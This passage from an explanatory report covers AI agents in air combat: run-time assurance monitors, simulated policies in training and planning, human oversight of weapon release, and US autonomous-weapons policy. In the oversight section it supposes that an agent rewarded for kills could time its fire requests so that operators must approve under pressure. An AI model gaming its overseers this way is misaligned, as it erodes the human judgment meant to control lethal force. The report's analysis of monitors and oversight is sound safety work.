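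Tests of uncrewed aircraft began with more of the scenario in software. In the December 2025 demonstration described by NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, two real target drones under orders from a simulated F/A-18 defended patrol areas against two simulated aircraft. This mixture lets testers study teamwork on real aircraft without risking a collision with the enemy. However, the simulated opponents reintroduce many of the modelling errors that flight tests are supposed to expose.

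The FQ-44A, built by Anduril, is one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announced in February that Hivemind had flown a single one for the first time, over the Mojave Desert. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine, reports that two flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range on 26 October and carried out coordinated BVR manoeuvres. Military Times' *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) describes the flight as a first for these aircraft. A formation flight tests whether two agents can share a plan and keep clear of each other, which they must do to fight as a team, but not whether the plan would work against an enemy.

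No public account of these tests appears to give a policy's win rate both in simulation and in flight, so it is unclear how much of the agents' simulated skill carries over to real aircraft. The tests do show that the gap between simulation and flight is small enough for agents to control fighters safely under supervision.

### Run-time assurance

On the X-62A, a separate system monitors the flight and overrides the agent when the aircraft comes near a limit, so safety does not depend on the agent. This is called run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that it is needed because testing and verification before deployment always leave a gap, since real conditions include situations nobody anticipated.

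The most common design is the Simplex architecture. As *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it, it combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the safe controller, but not the neural network. The system repeats the following steps many times a second:

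1. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and the command that the policy has just chosen.
2. It predicts whether the safe controller could still keep the aircraft within its limits if it took over a moment later.
3. If so, the policy's command goes through. If not, the monitor blocks it and switches to the safe controller, which flies a fixed recovery manoeuvre.
4. Once the aircraft is well inside its limits again, control returns to the policy or passes to a person.

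The prediction in the second step is essential because the monitor has to act while the recovery still works. An aircraft in a steep dive at 2,000 feet has not yet broken a limit of 1,000 feet, but it may already be too late for any manoeuvre to keep it above that limit.

The fourth step needs a margin too. If control returned as soon as the danger passed, a policy that kept commanding a dive would immediately trigger another recovery, and the aircraft would repeatedly dive and recover near the limit. Designers therefore usually require a larger margin for returning control to the policy than for taking it away.

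The X-62A's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, long before anyone flew a neural network on the aircraft. The Air Current reports that they monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the human safety pilot. It does not return control to the agent automatically. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, said a trip can be "disconcerting" because things still look bad at first and only slowly improve. But he also said the trips kept the risk of every test no higher than that of normal F-16 flying. This is an important reason the team could try so many unproven agents.

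An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over, so its fourth step must be to return control to the policy that caused the problem, send the aircraft home, or wait for a remote operator whose radio link an enemy may be jamming.

**Automatic ground-collision avoidance** uses the same principle to protect human pilots. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this fixed roll and pull as an example of a safe controller. Singletary and colleagues note that ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. The system does not need to determine the cause of a dive, so it can protect against a faulty policy as well as an unconscious pilot.

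### How early the recovery must begin

Singletary and colleagues' equations for flight with level wings allow a simple calculation of the altitude a recovery needs. If *V* is the speed, θ the angle of the flight path above the horizon, *N* the load factor in g, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, then

rate of climb = *V* sin θ

rate of change of θ = (*g*/*V*) × (*N* − cos θ).

Dividing the first equation by the second and adding up over the whole pull-up, from a dive at an angle *d* to level flight, gives

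altitude lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*N* − cos *d*)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose an aircraft dives at 30 degrees at a constant 800 feet per second and recovers at 4 g. The pull-up costs

(800²/32.2) × ln[(4 − 0.866)/3] ≈ 870 feet.

The aircraft also keeps descending at 400 feet per second until the pull-up begins, so if it takes 1.5 seconds to detect the danger, roll level and build up the load, that adds 600 feet. The table applies the same calculation to other dives above a floor of 18,700 feet, the floor Singletary and colleagues used in a flight test.

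| Dive angle | Lost before the pull-up | Lost during the pull-up | Recovery must begin by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 210 ft | 100 ft | 19,010 ft |
| 30 degrees | 600 ft | 870 ft | 20,170 ft |
| 60 degrees | 1,040 ft | 3,060 ft | 22,800 ft |

The same flight test had a ceiling of 22,700 feet. Under these assumptions, an aircraft could not fly a 60-degree dive anywhere between the two limits, because it would have to start its recovery above the ceiling.

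The accuracy of the monitor's calculation depends on its model of the aircraft. In the 30-degree dive, another half-second of delay increases the altitude lost by 200 feet, and pulling 3.5 g instead of 4 increases it by 170 feet. The sim-to-real gap therefore affects the monitor as well as the policy. Engineers can allow for the error with a larger safety margin, but this reduces the airspace the policy can use.

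### Blending instead of switching

A sudden switch can disrupt a fight that was never truly dangerous. Singletary and colleagues' system, Guardrails, takes over gradually instead. It continually simulates its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's present state, and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β*h*).

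When the margin is zero or negative, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how sharply the system intervenes. If β is 0.01 per foot, λ is below 1% at a margin of 500 feet and 37% at 100 feet. At 100 feet, if the pilot commands 0.5 g to steepen a dive and the backup commands 3 g, the aircraft receives a command for 1.4 g.

Guardrails completed 14 tests during five flights of the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits, in one test repeatedly for ten minutes. The aircraft stayed above the floor, below the ceiling and out of the forbidden airspace. The only breaches were the small excesses in load factor. Using a pilot was reasonable for a first trial, but an agent issuing 50 commands per second might press against the limits in ways no pilot thought of.

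The tests also showed a trade-off between protecting the aircraft and leaving the pilot free to fly it. Near the floor, the aircraft bounced gently as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but chose to leave the pilot more control. The system also began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which left the pilot with less usable altitude.

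### What a limit cannot judge

Such a monitor needs a quantity it can calculate from the aircraft's state, such as height above the altitude floor, and a backup manoeuvre that reliably keeps that quantity positive. Both exist for crashes, overloads and forbidden airspace, so engineers can limit these hazards even for a policy they do not understand.

A safety monitor cannot determine from an aircraft's position and speed whether it is hostile, because that depends on who is flying it, what they intend and what orders apply. The monitor could block any shot at an aircraft marked as friendly, but if the marking comes from the same incorrect sensor track that the policy used, the monitor will repeat the policy's error. A missile launch also has no equivalent of the pull-up that prevents a collision with the ground, since most of the consequences are out of the aircraft's control once it has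 fired.

Some rules of engagement translate into measurable limits. For example, a monitor can block any shot taken outside a marked area or with a teammate in the line of fire. According to Kohler, the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" in April 2026 that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking operational limits set by their users. Such limits can prevent a shot in the wrong place, but a policy can obey all of them and still attack an airliner inside the permitted area.

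A safe manoeuvre can be a bad tactic. A level turn away from a boundary is a sound way to avoid forbidden airspace, but it may present the aircraft's tail to a pursuer. An opponent who knows where the limits are could drive the aircraft towards them, wait for the predictable recovery and shoot. A monitor that checks only altitude and load would record the recovery as a success.

### Policies that never trained with the limits

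Adding limits after training can weaken a policy that was good without them. Suppose an agent trained in a simulator without structural limits has learned to escape by turning at 12 g. At 250 metres per second, the turn has a radius of about 530 metres. If a monitor then limits the aircraft to 9 g, the radius grows to about 710 metres, and an opponent the agent could have outturned at 12 g may stay behind it. The agent must then choose its later actions in a situation that its training may never have covered.

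The critic's estimates also become wrong, because they describe what happens when the aircraft carries out the policy's commands. The policy may receive no signal that the monitor has overridden it. If it commands a roll to the right and the aircraft rolls left, the result looks like a broken control surface, and the policy may respond by pushing harder against the limit.

The obvious remedy is to include the monitor in the simulator, so that the policy learns what the aircraft will do near each limit. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) also trains the policy on the commands that the monitor blocks. When the policy chooses an action from which the aircraft could not recover, the monitor blocks it and the training procedure stores it with a large penalty. The policy can thus learn to avoid such actions without the aircraft carrying them out, and training can continue while the system is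 in operation.

A very large penalty may keep the policy so far from the limits that it gives up useful manoeuvres. With no penalty, the policy may learn to dive at the ground and rely on the monitor to pull up, which fails when the monitor's model is wrong.

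## Simulated policies in pilot training and planning

A policy that never flies a real aircraft can still change how an air force fights, because pilots and planners learn from it. In *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, van Oijen and Toubman (2021) propose using simulated forces that learn as adaptive enemies for training, to develop and evaluate tactics, and to analyse possible courses of action. In all three uses, the policy can affect live weapons only through people's decisions. This is much safer than letting the policy fly a fighter, but only if those people can recognise bad advice.

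### What pilots want from an opponent

Källström, Granlund and Heintz, in *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, list several limits on training in real aircraft, including the cost of flying, scarce airspace, safety rules and the risk of revealing tactics to an enemy. An air force may also have no aircraft that perform like the enemy's. People can play the enemy in a simulator, but this takes up pilots and expensive equipment. Computer-controlled opponents are cheaper, but most follow scripts. According to *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, instructors have to micromanage them, although instructors are in short supply and should be giving trainees their full attention.

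Källström's team interviewed three experienced pilots and then surveyed 25, from the Swedish Air Force and Saab. On a scale of 1 to 10, the pilots rated statements about simulated aircraft for three stages: basic training, practice of tactical procedures, and full missions. They wanted the option of predictable opponents at every stage. A challenging opponent mattered little in basic training, where it can distract someone still learning to operate a radar, but mattered a great deal later. Explainable behaviour scored highly throughout, because pilots discuss each fight afterwards and want to know why the opponent fired when it did.

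The pilots did not want a perfect opponent. Human role-players adapt to a trainee's level and sometimes make small deliberate mistakes for the trainee to exploit. An agent rewarded only for winning has no reason to do this, so the agent with the highest win rate may be a poor teacher. Källström and colleagues suggest keeping the parts of the reward separate and letting designers choose how to combine them. In the simplest version, the agent maximises

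*u* = *w*₁*G*₁ + *w*₂*G*₂ + *w*₃*G*₃,

where the three returns *G* might stand for winning, following the enemy's doctrine and giving the trainee useful practice. A larger *w*₃ produces an opponent that leaves openings. However, someone has to measure useful practice, which is much harder than counting hits.

The researchers also tested how learned agents work alongside people. Teams of three aircraft had to get within 5 kilometres of three intruders, and in some runs a person flew one of the team's aircraft. Teams with and without a person both succeeded 80% of the time. Only three people took part, with five runs each, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. When two aircraft headed for the same intruder, people resolved the conflict faster than the agents did. The agents also turned far more often than people did, because their reward did not discourage it.

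### Flying against trained agents

In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected the Swiss group's agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations already use. People fly with or against the agents from a mock cockpit, and several can join to form mixed teams. VR-Forces sends each aircraft's position, orientation and velocity over a standard network protocol, and the policies use these data to choose their actions.

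The connection can send VR-Forces either the movement of the agent's aircraft or only the agent's action. In the first case, the training simulator calculates the movement, which keeps the flight physics that the policy learned with. In the second, VR-Forces calculates the movement using a flight model unfamiliar to the policy, which is an easy way to test whether the policy's tactics depend on quirks of the training simulator.

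The agents won 80% of ten-against-ten fights, again against opponents that used the same low-level policies. The paper reports no trial with pilots, but Selmonaj and colleagues plan to collect pilots' feedback and to train agents partly by imitating human flying. They are also building a version that trains inside VR-Forces, which would remove the mismatch between simulators. That version runs at only about ten steps per second, so a single copy would take about 26 days to complete the 22.5 million steps of one of Sun and Tan's training runs.

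### Searching for new tactics

The Swedish pilots thought that a learning opponent could find and exploit flaws in human tactics. Red Force Response, a British planning tool, applies the same idea to whole plans. The user enters a plan for the friendly "Blue" force, and the tool trains a policy to fight it as the enemy "Red" force. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues describe two test scenarios. In one, Red's strike aircraft, fighters and jammers must stop Blue armour from capturing two bridges. Red's reward depended on results, such as destroyed units, and not on how Red achieved them. After 17,587 training battles, Red won 91% of the time against a stronger Blue force.

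In the other scenario, a coastal defence, the team also tried rewarding the agent for curiosity. A second network predicts the next state of the battle, and the agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is less accurate. Because this network keeps learning, familiar situations soon bring little reward, and the agent has to try something new.

A winning attack is useful to a planner even if no real enemy would fight that way, because it points to a possible hole in the plan. Failing to find one does not show that the plan is sound, because a better search might succeed, just as a better exploiter might.

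Some discoveries will come from errors in the simulator, because a curiosity reward is largest where the simulation behaves unexpectedly, including where it has bugs. Heron's near-collisions in the AlphaDogfight Trials were a new tactic, but they depended on a simulator that did not penalise near misses. Looking for new tactics may still be the best use of a simulated policy. A real discovery could save aircraft, and a false one only takes some of an analyst's time if people check it before anyone relies on it.

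### Comparing plans and forces

Planners also want to know which of several plans is best. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, a study by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) connected learning algorithms to a standard US defence department combat simulator. The agents planned highly simplified missions against surface-to-air missiles and learned to cooperate, with strike aircraft exploiting the effects of jammers and decoys on a missile site. The researchers expected trained policies to adapt fairly easily to different numbers and positions of aircraft and missile sites, which would let planners try variations quickly.

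They also found that learning was inefficient and sometimes collapsed. Small missions did not clearly show how much computing would be needed for a realistic mission with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites. Changing the reward could alter behaviour drastically, often in unexpected ways.

The lack of real data may be the hardest of these problems to solve. Zhang and colleagues note that very few real missions have been flown against air defences and that virtually all of them succeeded. Nearly all examples of failure therefore have to come from the simulator. Planners most need to know when a plan will fail, but they have the least evidence for checking the simulator's predictions of failure.

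A later RAND study, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024), compared AI with conventional mathematical optimisation for planning routes through enemy airspace. AI typically did worse. But optimisation solves a fixed problem, while a learned policy can respond to a newly discovered threat in seconds instead of minutes. Scholl and colleagues recommend using learned policies to reroute uncrewed aircraft, with operators judging the routes and using the time gained to work out better ones. This use is sensible, but much narrower than choosing between whole plans.

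Armed forces are nevertheless paying for broader tools. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning* reports a $17 million US Air Force contract for software that quickly generates and reviews multiple operational plans.

Work by Airbus and the German armed forces on land battles shows how hard it is to test a plan fairly. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025) train an agent to carry out a given plan and then look for where the plan fails. Rewarding the agent for following the plan did not work, so they blocked every action that departed from it. The agent now always follows the plan, but because it cannot leave its route to avoid a threat, it may make the plan look worse than it would under a sensible commander.

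Luck in training matters even more when a planner compares two plans with one trained policy each. If it shifts each win rate by a typical 5 percentage points, the typical error in the difference is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points,

so a five-point lead means very little. Four training runs per plan would halve the error. The same applies to a comparison of forces, for example eight new fighters against twelve older ones.

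### How an optimistic missile range reaches a plan

More training runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. In an invented example, a simulator gives an air force's missile a range of 70 kilometres against an approaching aircraft, but the true range is 56 kilometres. The enemy's missile has a range of 60 kilometres. The two aircraft fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, so the distance between them shrinks by 6 kilometres every ten seconds.

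In training, the agent learns to fire at 70 kilometres and turn away. If the turn takes ten seconds and the missile needs no further guidance, the agent never comes closer than 64 kilometres, and the enemy cannot hit it. The agent wins nearly every fight, and further tests in the same simulator only confirm the result.

A planning tool that uses the same missile data assigns each shot a 50% chance of hitting. It calculates that four fighters with four missiles each can stop eight attackers (16 × 0.5 = 8). The planner accepts this result and sends the remaining fighters elsewhere. Meanwhile, pilots practise the 70-kilometre shot, which works in the simulator.

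All 16 missiles fall short, leaving four fighters with no missiles against eight attackers. If the pilots instead hold their fire until the enemy is 56 kilometres away, they spend about seven seconds within the enemy's range before they can shoot.

The agent's win rate, the planning tool and the pilots' own experience all supported the plan, but they were not independent evidence because all three depended on the same wrong number.

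Such an error is easy to make because a missile's range depends on how its target moves. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second for 54 seconds can hit an aircraft that is 70 kilometres away at launch and approaching at 300 metres per second. If the aircraft turns and flies away at the same speed when the missile is launched, the missile must be launched from within 38 kilometres. The British tool's air scenario used generic weapons, each with a maximum range that formed a sphere around the unit carrying it. This is adequate for showing that the method works, but a single sphere cannot represent both ranges.

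Comparing many plans makes the problem worse, for the same reason that the best-scoring of PHANG-MAN's 13 versions probably looked better than it was. Suppose that 100 plans would each succeed 60% of the time, and that the simulator's estimates of their success rates are typically off by 5 percentage points, independently for each plan. The best-looking plan would then appear to succeed about 72% of the time, compared with about 68% if there were only ten plans.

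A planner can look for this weakness by changing the missile's range and running the simulation again. In the example, the agent loses 6 kilometres while turning and has to stay beyond 60, so the tactic is safe only if the missile reaches at least 66 kilometres, just 6% less than the range used in the simulator. The planner can then ask a weapons specialist whether the missile reaches that far. Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing a simulator's speed against its accuracy, and thresholds like this one show where accuracy matters most.

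### Explaining a policy's choices

A neural network does not give reasons for its actions, so researchers have developed ways to extract something similar. One is reward decomposition, which *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) applies to air combat. Instead of predicting a single return for each action, the software predicts a separate return for each part of the reward:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*hits(*s*, *a*) + *Q*losses(*s*, *a*) + *Q*missiles(*s*, *a*).

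For the agent with the optimistic missile, the predictions might be as follows.

| Action | Hits | Own losses | Missiles used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at 70 km | +5.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Approach to 55 km, then fire | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The agent fires early because this avoids most losses and gives up few hits. A weapons specialist might notice that +5.0 is far too high for a shot from 70 kilometres. A planner without that knowledge would probably find the explanation convincing, because it describes the policy correctly and the error is in the simulator.

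A counterfactual test changes one input, such as the distance, and checks whether the policy still fires. A summary picks out the moments with the largest gap between the best and worst predicted returns, so a person can review the decisions that mattered most. Researchers can also train a decision tree to imitate the network. People can read a small tree, but one large enough to match the network's performance is often too large to follow.

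Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, review methods for explaining agents' decisions and adapt several to simulated air combat. They want to link the agents' tactics to reasoning that people can follow, for planning and for training military personnel. They consider the lack of explanations a major obstacle to using these agents in sensitive military settings.

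Some evidence suggests that explanations help people understand a policy. In user studies outside air combat, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that its summaries and explanations improved users' performance without slowing their responses. Studies with simple games have also found that reward decomposition helps people understand an agent's preferences.

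A planner can understand a policy and still miss that it depends on a false assumption. To test whether explanations help planners notice such assumptions, researchers could give them a mixture of sound plans and plans with a planted error, such as the 70-kilometre missile, and provide explanations to only half of the planners. They would count how many errors each group caught and how many sound plans it wrongly rejected. No published study appears to have done this for air combat. For now, checking the missile's real range with a specialist is a more reliable safeguard than an explanation of why the policy fired.

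## Human oversight of weapon use

A person supervising an armed uncrewed aircraft may have only seconds to check an AI's decision, and in parts of a fight no time at all, whereas a planner can spend days checking a simulated policy's advice. How much the supervisor can control depends on whether the delegated decision is how to fly, which target to pursue, or whether to fire.

### Flying, choosing a target and firing

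People can set limits in advance for a run-time assurance system to enforce, watch where the aircraft is going, and switch the agent off. They cannot review each control input when the agent makes 50 a second.

Choosing a target at long range is much slower. Two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second take 50 seconds to go from 70 kilometres apart to 40. In that time a person can compare the radar track with identification signals, flight plans and orders, and perhaps ask someone else.

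The decision to fire has to come before launch. A long-range missile may then fly for half a minute (28 to 36 seconds in Sun and Tan's test case), but this gives little chance to reverse the decision. The AIM-120, a common US air-to-air missile, uses its own radar in the last part of its flight, so it may still find something to hit if the aircraft stops sending it updates. An enemy missile's flight time does limit how long a person has to decide whether to fire back.

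| Decision | Time available | What a person can review |
|---|---|---|
| One control input | 0.02 seconds | only the limits set beforehand and the recording afterwards |
| Gunfire in a head-on pass | about 1.5 seconds | the choice of opponent, before the pass |
| Reply to a missile already in flight | up to about 30 seconds | whether the threat is real, and who fired |
| Long-range target and first launch | up to about a minute | identity, orders, and who else is near the line of fire |

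Delegating the flying to an agent also affects the decisions left to the human operator. Suppose an enemy missile has a range of 60 kilometres, and the agent does not ask for permission to fire until the enemy is 62 kilometres away. The operator has about three seconds before the aircraft comes within the enemy's range, and refusing may mean losing the aircraft. If the agent is trained with a simulated operator that approves urgent requests more readily, a policy rewarded for kills could learn to make its requests urgent.

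### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the aircraft waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless the person intervenes. The difference matters most when the person does not respond. Suppose the radio link is down 20% of the time, and an operator who can be reached stops 90% of attacks on wrong targets and never stops a correct one. The share of wrong attacks that go ahead is

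in the loop: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

on the loop: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%.

But the aircraft with a human in the loop also loses 20% of its correct shots, so commanders may prefer the other arrangement.

Either arrangement needs information, time, authority and a working link. Information is the easiest of these to overestimate. If the display shows a red symbol because the aircraft's software has classified a track as hostile, an operator who confirms that the symbol is red has not checked the classification. Checking it requires a separate source, such as another radar or a record of civilian flights. The operator also has to know which decision the approval covers. In Sun and Tan's simulator, ordinary code picks the target, so a person who reviewed only the policy's decision to fire would not have reviewed the choice of target.

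Time runs short quickly when one person supervises several aircraft. Suppose that each aircraft sends an average of one request a minute, at random moments, and that each request takes 15 seconds to judge. If the operator is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator even looks at a request:

wait = 15 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds.

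| Aircraft supervised | Average wait | Wait plus decision | Distance closed at 600 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | 17.5 s | 10.5 km |
| 2 | 7.5 s | 22.5 s | 13.5 km |
| 3 | 22.5 s | 37.5 s | 22.5 km |

With four aircraft, requests arrive as fast as the operator can judge them, so the backlog keeps growing. Real requests would probably cause a longer backlog than randomly timed ones, because several aircraft tend to meet the enemy at the same moment.

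An operator has authority over weapon use if their refusal stops the shot and they can refuse without expecting punishment for a missed opportunity. The data link has to carry the request to fire, the evidence for it and the operator's answer, and jamming can disrupt all three at once.

In the VENOM flights, which DARPA calls human-on-the-loop tests, an AI agent flew a standard F-16. They met these conditions unusually well because the supervisor sat in the cockpit, could see outside, and needed no radio link to take over. The flights are therefore weak evidence about supervising armed aircraft from a distance. They also tested oversight of flying, which is a different task from judging whether an aircraft is hostile.

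### What DARPA measured about trust

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the X-62A dogfights, also aimed to measure whether pilots trusted an agent to fight at close range while they managed the wider battle. SpaceWar's *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physiological responses, which researchers used as signs of whether a pilot trusted the AI. In January 2023 the Test Pilot School held a "Trust Capstone" event in simulators to study how well pilots and agents were aligned, and planned follow-up flights in the X-62A to calibrate that trust.

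DARPA does not appear to have published the sensor results, so the programme's public record does not show how much pilots trusted the agents or whether that trust was justified. The measurements would also need careful interpretation, because a calm pilot may trust the agent or may have missed a danger, and a fast heartbeat may come from a hard turn rather than distrust.

Measuring trust, however accurately, does not show whether it is well calibrated, because that depends on whether it rises and falls with the agent's reliability. To test this, researchers could introduce known faults into some flights, then count how often pilots took over when they needed to and how often they took over unnecessarily. Both counts are needed, because a pilot who never intervened would make no unnecessary takeovers but would miss every necessary one.

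### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

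Trained weapon operators can trust an automated system too much, and their training can encourage this. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, the Tornado's identification system did not respond, and a person decided to fire. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Many air-combat decisions allow less time than that.

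Operators can also rely too little on an automated system. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An operator who has seen one false alarm might likewise reject later warnings that are correct.

How much people know about AI seems to affect whether they trust it too much or too little. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could lead operators to rely on AI too much, though the participants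 were members of the general public.

The harm from each kind of error depends on how rare real enemies are. In the earlier example, an agent meets 1,000 aircraft, ten of them hostile, and proposes to attack nine of the hostile aircraft and about ten of the others. The table adds four invented reviewers to this example. The over-reliant reviewer approves every correct attack and 65% of the wrong ones, a figure taken from the students.

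| Reviewer | Approves correct attacks | Approves wrong attacks | Hostile aircraft attacked | Others attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | all | 9 | 10 |
| Over-reliant | 100% | 65% | 9 | 6 |
| Distrustful | 60% | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| Well calibrated | 90% | 10% | 8 | 1 |

Even the over-reliant reviewer prevents about a third of the attacks on the wrong aircraft, so imperfect oversight still has some value. But two in five of the attacks this reviewer approves are still aimed at the wrong aircraft, and knowing that a human approved every attack would not reveal that error rate.

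### Who authorised the missile shots of 2026

The US Air Force has fired missiles from both aircraft types in the first round of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. Anduril's YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in a test the Air Force announced on 15 July 2026. The target was "digital", meaning it existed only in software.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one "remains exclusively with a human operator". By Anduril's account, a person authorised the July test shot. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes the company's vice president Mark Shushnar, who said that its software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the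 aircraft fired "as instructed".

It is less clear how much that person left to the aircraft. In the same official release, General Dale White, who manages major weapon programmes, said that such tests show the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true if the operator approves a target and the software then chooses the flight path and the moment of launch. The operator's control depends on how narrow the parameters are. Allowing the aircraft to fire at one track within the next 20 seconds is close to deciding on a single shot. If the operator instead allowed it to fire at anything hostile in an area for the next hour, the software would choose the target.

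General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target in November, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Public accounts of the test do not identify who authorised the launch, but the Air Force's programme-wide rule implies that a human operator did. According to the official release quoted in Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026), earlier flights with inert missiles had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely.

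These checks matter because an operator has no control if the aircraft misreads a command. But the identity of a digital target is never in doubt, so the shots did not test whether an operator would notice that the software had picked the wrong aircraft. Australia used a more realistic target in December 2025, when its MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, according to Breaking Defense. Even then, everyone involved presumably knew what the target was.

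Both US types are due to take part in an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details afterwards. Data on how many requests operators refused, and how long they took to decide, would be more informative than another successful launch.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its latest public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate.

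That vagueness is partly deliberate. The wording dates from the 2012 version, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls it a centrepiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it. A flexible standard is practical because the right amount of human judgment differs between a ship under missile attack and a patrol near an airline route, but it also lets a department describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

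The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomous systems generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. Semi-autonomous systems do not need these approvals unless they have a mode intended for autonomous operation.

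The Air Force describes its CCA as semi-autonomous. By that description, the aircraft need no senior review, even if a neural network does all the flying. A software update that let them choose their own targets would make that review necessary without changing how they look from outside.

The directive also exempts some defensive systems that act under an operator's supervision, including those that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning objects. An uncrewed fighter that shoots at an incoming missile could fall under this exemption, but that is much harder to argue for one that shoots at a crewed enemy fighter.

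Some of the requirements deal directly with problems that learned policies raise:

- Tests must give enough confidence that a system works against adaptive enemies who take realistic countermeasures. Published win rates against fixed opponents are a long way from this.
- A system must complete an attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or ask for further instructions.
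- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
- An approved autonomous system needs a new senior review if its algorithms have changed so much that they fall outside the original approval.

The last of these is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because retraining may change every weight in the network, and therefore how the aircraft behaves, without changing the program's code. The policy section of the directive does not explain how to decide whether a retrained network "substantially" differs from the old one.

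It is also hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to undergo it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the process in cases of urgent military need.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June ordering an update of the directive. The order implies that the directive was still in force then, whatever the effect of the January memo. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide, though it may soon be out of date.

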